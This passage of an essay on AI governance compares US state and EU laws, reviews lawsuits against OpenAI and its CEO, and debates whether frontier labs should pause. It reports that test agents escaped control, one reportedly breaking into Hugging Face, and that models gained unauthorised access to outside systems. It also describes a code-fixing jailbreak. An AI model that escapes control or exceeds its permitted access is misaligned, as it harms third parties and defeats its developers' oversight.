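| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
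| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the act | Under a general EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the regulator fine an executive? | No | No | No |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The company, not its executives, would pay, but a fine that large would at least get the board's attention.

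The American state laws also face a threat from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, because that would take Congress or a court.

### Which warnings the law protects

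SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard would help a safety researcher whose employer gave vague reasons for the dismissal.

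It would probably not have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, because outside evaluators are not on the list of people to whom staff can report. The METR employees who now work inside Anthropic have a similar problem, because they are not Anthropic's employees and California's lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader, since it covers contractors and sometimes protects people who go to the press.

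Large developers in California must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive it. This makes it harder for other officers and directors to claim later that they didn't know, but a report can take up to about three months to reach them. OpenAI staff first noticed an agent on the improvised message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If someone had filed a report that day, the directors could lawfully have received it after the attack was over.

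### Directors' duties

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns, the public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. A 2% stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $10 billion when the company restructured in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500 billion.

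In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough to bring a challenge. Anthropic's stock-market listing has therefore opened its directors to challenges from far more people, some of whom will want more profit rather than more caution. Such challenges are hard to win, because courts accept an informed, disinterested decision about the balance unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors also rarely owe damages for an honest mistake.

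Shareholders have a better chance when a board made no attempt to monitor the danger. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Boeing's directors later settled a similar claim over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million. In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to executives in a case about McDonald's. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so their directors could answer a claim that they had no system of oversight. They would be at greater legal risk if minutes showed that a committee had received a clear warning and done nothing. Even then, they might not pay much themselves, since insurers covered Boeing's settlement.

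### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's directors have further duties because a charity controls the company. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI needed the consent of those in California and Delaware to restructure. The terms it accepted give the Safety and Security Committee its power to halt a release, and they require directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance, and it promised California to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

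These terms are more useful than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation because a public official can go to court over them. But an attorney general has to find out about a breach and then choose to act. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argued that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission or its charitable assets.

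By early September, Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, noted that he had cleared the company's restructuring a year earlier. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

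### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and flexible areas of law. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers a whole community. California used it to make paint companies pay towards removing lead paint from homes. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

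The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the company was assuring the public at the time that it ran such tests under strict control. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

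Bonta's most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because it could include agents that briefly opened a forbidden website as well as agents that attacked another company. Bonta says OpenAI would not supply the details, but a court can now order it to.

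OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He has a point, since Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. But a problem the whole industry knew about is also easier to foresee. The reply would be stronger if OpenAI could show its precautions matched those of other careful developers.

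The complaint names no executive as a defendant. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, along with "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or organisations later. The complaint's introduction blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety. Blaming a culture means the state doesn't have to prove who made each decision, but Dennis Thompson would ask who created that culture or could have changed it, and the introduction leaves that out.

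Bonta wants an injunction as well as money. An injunction against a company also binds its officers, and a judge can punish an officer who knowingly disobeys it. If the court required OpenAI to monitor every test, for example, a judge could punish an executive who knowingly approved an unmonitored one.

Private groups have asked the courts for more. Four days before California sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs usually have to show that they have suffered a particular harm or are about to, which is difficult when the feared catastrophe has not happened.

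### The cases that name Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. In the complaint, he seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct as founder and CEO". ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* explains that the state accuses both Altman and the company of deceptive practices, and also claims negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It accuses only the company of fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

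Chief executives are not liable for everything their company does; in general, a plaintiff has to show that the executive took part in the wrongful act or directed it. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs in seven private suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. The case against Altman would be much stronger if documents showed that he read those warnings and set the release date anyway than if the warnings never reached him.

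These cases concern what a chatbot told its users, so they would not directly settle who is responsible for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. They could still show how closely courts will examine a chief executive's role in a release. Even a judgment against Altman might not cost him much, because companies commonly cover legal costs and damages for executives who acted in good faith.

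### The order that shut down two Claude models

The federal government moved much faster in June 2026, when it imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026). Officials had first called Dario Amodei about the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported.

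Accounts of that call differ. Officials complained that Amodei did not take the problem seriously enough. Mowshowitz says Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. Both could describe the same conversation, since someone who expects a model to come offline may hear a technical explanation as a refusal. Mowshowitz opposed the order, and his account is second-hand.

He had a good technical objection. The jailbreak was a request for Fable to fix a piece of code, which led it to find security flaws that an attacker could exploit. In the demonstration, it found only flaws that two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also find easily. The government said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible, because a model that can repair flaws has to be able to find them. Officials could answer that a stronger model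 might still find flaws the older ones would miss. A week later the models were still offline.

The order held Anthropic to account in the sense that it reversed a release its chief executive had defended. But the company had no published standard to meet beforehand, and there was only a phone call instead of a hearing. An executive facing this kind of power has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, which does not in itself make a model safer. This helps explain why Amodei wants the government's power to block models to follow a defined process.

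The White House has also tried persuasion. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Companies are free to decline, and the joint commitment that six companies signed in September is not legally enforceable either. But a public promise can still have some legal force. If a company told its customers that it had embedded evaluators when it did not, a state could sue it for deception, much as California is suing over OpenAI's assurances about its tests.

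### How Britain holds bankers responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. It works in four steps:

1. Regulators approve each person before they take one of a bank's most senior posts.
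2. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators identify the manager responsible for that area.
4. They can fine or ban that manager if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

An early version of the rules would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped this before it took effect. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

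The case most relevant to AI concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that the supplier was ready, without making sure the bank checked them properly. An AI executive who approves a release based on a reassuring summary could be in much the same position.

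When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules were improving individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have punished few senior managers, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove. In 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden but keep its core.

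Better evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from nineteenth-century New England, where new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that these bankers' banks took more risk and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The study measured financial risk to the bankers' own households, so its findings apply less to executives whose companies insure them.

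### Personal duties for AI executives

American law requires the chief executive of a listed company to certify its regular financial reports personally, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. Amodei has had this duty since Anthropic's listing, but nobody has to certify the company's risk reports in the same way.

Lawmakers and regulators have considered giving individual executives formal responsibilities for AI. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers removed that penalty in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the following month. In Britain, a bill from the Conservative peer Chris Holmes would require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. British financial regulators asked in 2022 whether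 banks should have a senior manager specifically for AI, and most respondents thought the existing rules were enough.

The duty could fall on the wrong person. If OpenAI gave it to Saachi Jain, its interim head of safety systems, she could face a fine for a release that Altman had approved over her objections. Britain's regime reduces this problem because regulators can compare a bank's map of responsibilities with how the bank really works. An AI version would have to include the chief executive and the head of research, who decide when training starts and how much time the testers get.

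The main objection to personal liability is that it may discourage candour. Regulators and outside evaluators depend on companies for nearly everything they know about unreleased models. An executive who could be fined for a dangerous test result might avoid ordering the test, route every discussion through lawyers, or ask staff not to write the result down. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026, and its leaders might have disclosed fewer if each had exposed them to a personal penalty.

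Aviation offers a partial answer. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect executives who report an incident within a few days, and reserve personal penalties for those who conceal one or fail to set up adequate monitoring. If executives were judged on whether they took reasonable steps, they would then risk more by avoiding bad news than by reporting it. This works only if investigators can discover what a company did not report, so it depends on whistleblowers and on evaluators with real access.

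## Is it right to lead a company that builds this technology?

Some critics object to anyone leading a company that builds this technology, even an executive who obeys every law and keeps every promise. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction from AI and carried on building AI. Most people in this debate accept that the danger is real, and some were once on good terms with the companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

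The leaders' defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build extremely capable AI whatever this company does.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. So a careful person may lead such a company.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei's January essay as "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless", which is the first premise. Amodei's main argument for the second premise is the race to the top.

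### Would somebody else build it?

The first premise looks true for any one company on its own. Cotra (2026) wrote in June in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would switch and its competitors would hire its staff.

But the close race also limits how much good Anthropic can do by leading. If it dropped out, the new leader would probably be OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic's lead does good only to the extent that it behaves better than they would. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index put Anthropic only slightly ahead of OpenAI. Defenders who compare Anthropic with a reckless developer overstate the importance of its lead, at least while the reckless developers are well behind.

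The premise is also harder to defend when many people act on it. OpenAI's founders offered a safer alternative to Google. Some of their staff left to start Anthropic, Elon Musk founded xAI after deciding that a pause was unrealistic, and Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder could sincerely believe he would be more careful than the others, but together they made the race more crowded. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why such founders should distrust their own judgement. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefit.

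According to VandeHei, Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who decided that America had to build or control the atomic bomb or lose to Nazi Germany. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, joined the Manhattan Project for the same reason and left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. His departure did not stop the bomb, which supports the view that one person's refusal changes little. But the project also continued after many of its scientists had lost their original reason for joining. An AI company that justifies its work by its rivals' progress needs to keep checking whether those rivals would go ahead without it, and employees with valuable shares have little reason to check.

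### When does care outweigh speed?

A careful company can lower the risk of catastrophe through its own conduct and its influence on others, but it can also raise the risk by speeding up the field. In a toy calculation with invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 30% without the company, and the company's care lowers it by five percentage points.

| Chance without the company | Effect of its care | Effect of its acceleration | Chance with the company |
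|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 points | +2 points | 27% |
| 30% | −5 points | +5 points | 30% |
| 30% | −5 points | +8 points | 33% |

The company does good until its acceleration adds five points of risk, and harm beyond that. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting figure, which nobody can measure. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, at 10% or more. The AI Futures Project has used 75% as an example for a race at full speed. In practice, though, someone's view of the starting figure will affect their estimates of the other two. A person who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless will not expect care to reduce the risk by many points.

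Acceleration is the easiest of the three to estimate, but only in months. Researchers can compare release dates to estimate how much later a rival would have built the same thing. Even that comparison is ambiguous, because OpenAI and Google had products competing with Claude Code within four months, either because Anthropic spurred them on or because they had nearly finished their own. The effects of care are harder to estimate, since a list of the safety practices that competitors copied doesn't show how much danger each one removed.

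Weighing the company's care against the acceleration it causes requires an estimate of how much each extra month of safety research lowers the risk. If a month lowered it by half a percentage point, the company's care would make up for ten months of acceleration. If a month lowered it by two points, that care would make up for only two and a half months. Amodei wants an extra year or two because he thinks time for alignment is valuable, so by his own reasoning any time lost because of Anthropic was valuable too.

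Amodei used to be warier of pushing AI forward quickly. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes an old podcast interview in which Amodei said "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations. rahulxyz also complains that the companies released models that beat their previous best within about two weeks of endorsing a slower pace.

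Whether Anthropic is careful also depends on which harms count. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that Anthropic has always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from existing models. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions fraud schemes and attempts to write malware with Claude. Criminals would probably have used another chatbot if Claude had not existed, so this misuse affects estimates of Anthropic's net impact less than it affects whether the company can be called careful.

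### Refusing even if the sum favours building

Some people would refuse to lead such a company even if they thought its benefits outweighed its harms. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a post researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the post, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions.

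Carlsmith includes a version of this among the reasons a developer might drop out of the race. Its leaders could decide that destroying humanity themselves is unacceptable even if someone else would do it anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) does not believe strictly in moral rules of this kind, but in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* he says that racing to superintelligence probably breaks one. He thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

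George's choice is easier than Amodei's in one respect, because George can do good just by working slowly. Anthropic's strategy requires it to keep up with its competitors, so the careful person has to do the dangerous work almost as zealously as the person he displaces.

### Soares and the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his criticism on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power" to change the circumstances. He argues that if Amodei believes the race compels him to build the technology,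 he should work harder to end the race than to win it.

Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders don't behave as people with their stated beliefs would. His clearest example is a television interview from September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon had not been mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he mentioned the "chance that things go wrong". A leader who wanted voters to demand a slowdown would have had good reason to say yes.

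Amodei has done much to change the circumstances. He has let outside evaluators into his company and asked for a law that could block the company's training runs, publishing an outline of it 11 days after Soares's post. It would be unfair to fail Amodei merely for falling short of "everything in your power", because no one fully meets that standard. A better criticism is that Anthropic was lobbying for less in the leaked draft bill than Amodei had asked for in public.

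Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable. When the head of a leading AI company says this, governments have another reason not to attempt a pause. But if Amodei sincerely thinks a pause would be bad for the world, he isn't neglecting the duty Soares describes. He and Soares disagree about what the new circumstances should be.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

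Soares leaves open whether a careful company should stop by itself. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Against SURA* (October 2026) that it should not. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, its supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander complains that SURA's supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

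He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, Plan C. Under that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously would build a lead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and spend the time on safety. If they stopped earlier, less careful companies would be ahead when AI reached that point.

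Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander with an economic argument. Monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and all of them would then take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he considers continuing much safer than Soares does.

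In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks the morality of Plan C, using one of Alexander's own ideas against him. Alexander once distinguished asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. Buterin argues that racing to build AI first is symmetric, because a nationalist who wants his own country to dominate can follow the same plan as Anthropic, and so can any company that thinks it is the good one. He judges the plan by what would happen if everyone reasoned this way, and concludes that the race would speed up.

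Alexander replied that he favours bargaining too. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him as saying his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. His preference for a pause answers the charge that he wants a race, but Buterin's test still applies to what the companies do if bargaining fails.

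*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) gives the most practical reply. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, one company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, on terms that suit its own teams. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Irving also disputes the idea that a company would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than to pause alone. Keeping such a promise requires managers to act on ambiguous evidence about competitors, which companies are not good at.

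Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander's strongest point is the need for a fallback. He agrees that the world should prepare for both plans, but doesn't think every person or company has to. He thinks a reasonable amount of stopping and warning would probably help even Plan C.

### What Carlsmith's numbers imply

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, has a simple model that shows what Irving and Alexander disagree about. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. In his purely illustrative figures, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

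A company should rush if its competitor is certain to, but if the competitor is willing to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which is hard to justify by the prospect of winning. Carlsmith concludes that this is more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Expectations can then be self-fulfilling, so a leader who keeps saying that others will go ahead regardless may help to make it true.

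The same figures show how likely a competitor has to be to follow for stopping to reduce the risk. Suppose you would certainly win the race. If you stop, and the competitor follows with probability *s*, the risk is 10*s* + 60(1 − *s*) per cent. This equals the 50% risk from racing when *s* is 20%, so on extinction risk alone you should stop if your competitor is more than 20% likely to follow. If two competitors decided independently and both had to follow, each would need to be about 45% likely to do so.

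Irving's version requires a much lower chance that others will follow. If a company resumes training when nobody follows, and the lost time raises the risk from 50% to 52%, pausing breaks even at a little under a 5% chance that others follow. Small measures have already had some success, as when Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Nobody has tried a long pause, so any estimate of the chance that others would follow one is a guess.

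Carlsmith also acknowledges limits to his model. A competitor who doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what others do. Efforts at restraint can also backfire by concentrating power or letting authoritarian governments pull ahead. He supports building the ability to slow down, but disagrees with those who would give up nearly all technical safety work to campaign for it.

### Who gave the companies the authority?

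In all of these calculations, an executive is in charge of a risk to everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks he should not set the pace. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf's example is the embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that, he expects money to compromise the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn, he expects them to eventually apply for those jobs. If they earn the same, he expects them to depend on the companies' funders. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting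 firm that approved Enron's books.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for a federal agency that could block releases. But Anthropic still had a large part in writing the rules it proposed to follow. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a similar complaint about a time when Anthropic changed a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers objected. He thinks the company's error was that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He adds that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many of the industry's leaders thoughtful and serious.

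People who agree on little else share this objection. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, from November 2026, urges readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories include Soares and Irving, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI to develop faster. The statement also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but "quietly" is an unfair description of the largest revision, which Anthropic announced and defended in public.

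Governments may not want to set the pace of AI development. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and Congress has passed nothing to address it. If only an elected government has the right to slow AI down, then for now nobody with that right is using it. But a company needs nobody's permission to hold back its own model, whereas building one exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. Karpf's argument is therefore much stronger against an executive who speeds up than against one who waits.

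### How much does the individual matter?

If competition determines what every company does, it makes little sense to praise or blame the person at the top. VandeHei describes Hassabis as a scientist "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want". Researchers also constrain executives. Brookings' *Researchers united* cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but a leader who lost such people would soon struggle to build these models.

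Shareholder pressure is a weaker excuse. The founders of Anthropic and Meta can outvote their investors, and in practice Musk can too. At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "are the ones who actually have governance power", according to the law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026). Amodei could accept a large loss for safety, and investors could do little except sell their shares.

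Leaders under similar pressure have chosen differently. Altman postponed a stock-market listing while Amodei went ahead with one, and OpenAI paused some training soon after Anthropic had said it did not need to. Meta refused the European code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. These comparisons can't separate a leader's influence from the company's circumstances. OpenAI had just suffered a serious breach, for example, and may have been less ready to sell shares. Most of the differences over pace are also only days or weeks. Even under competition, executives seem to have plenty of freedom to decide how carefully they build AI, but less influence over whether anyone builds it.

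An executive who speeds up can have a larger effect than one who holds back. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about ten weeks later Google announced a rival. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, while OpenAI's decision changed the plans of every other company. A leader who wants to slow the field therefore has to hold back and also persuade others to do so, which is close to what Soares asks of Amodei.

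Google DeepMind may soon provide a cleaner test than any of these, because its owner, its competitors and nearly all of its staff stayed the same when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026. If the company's safety decisions change noticeably over the next year or two, the person in charge probably mattered.
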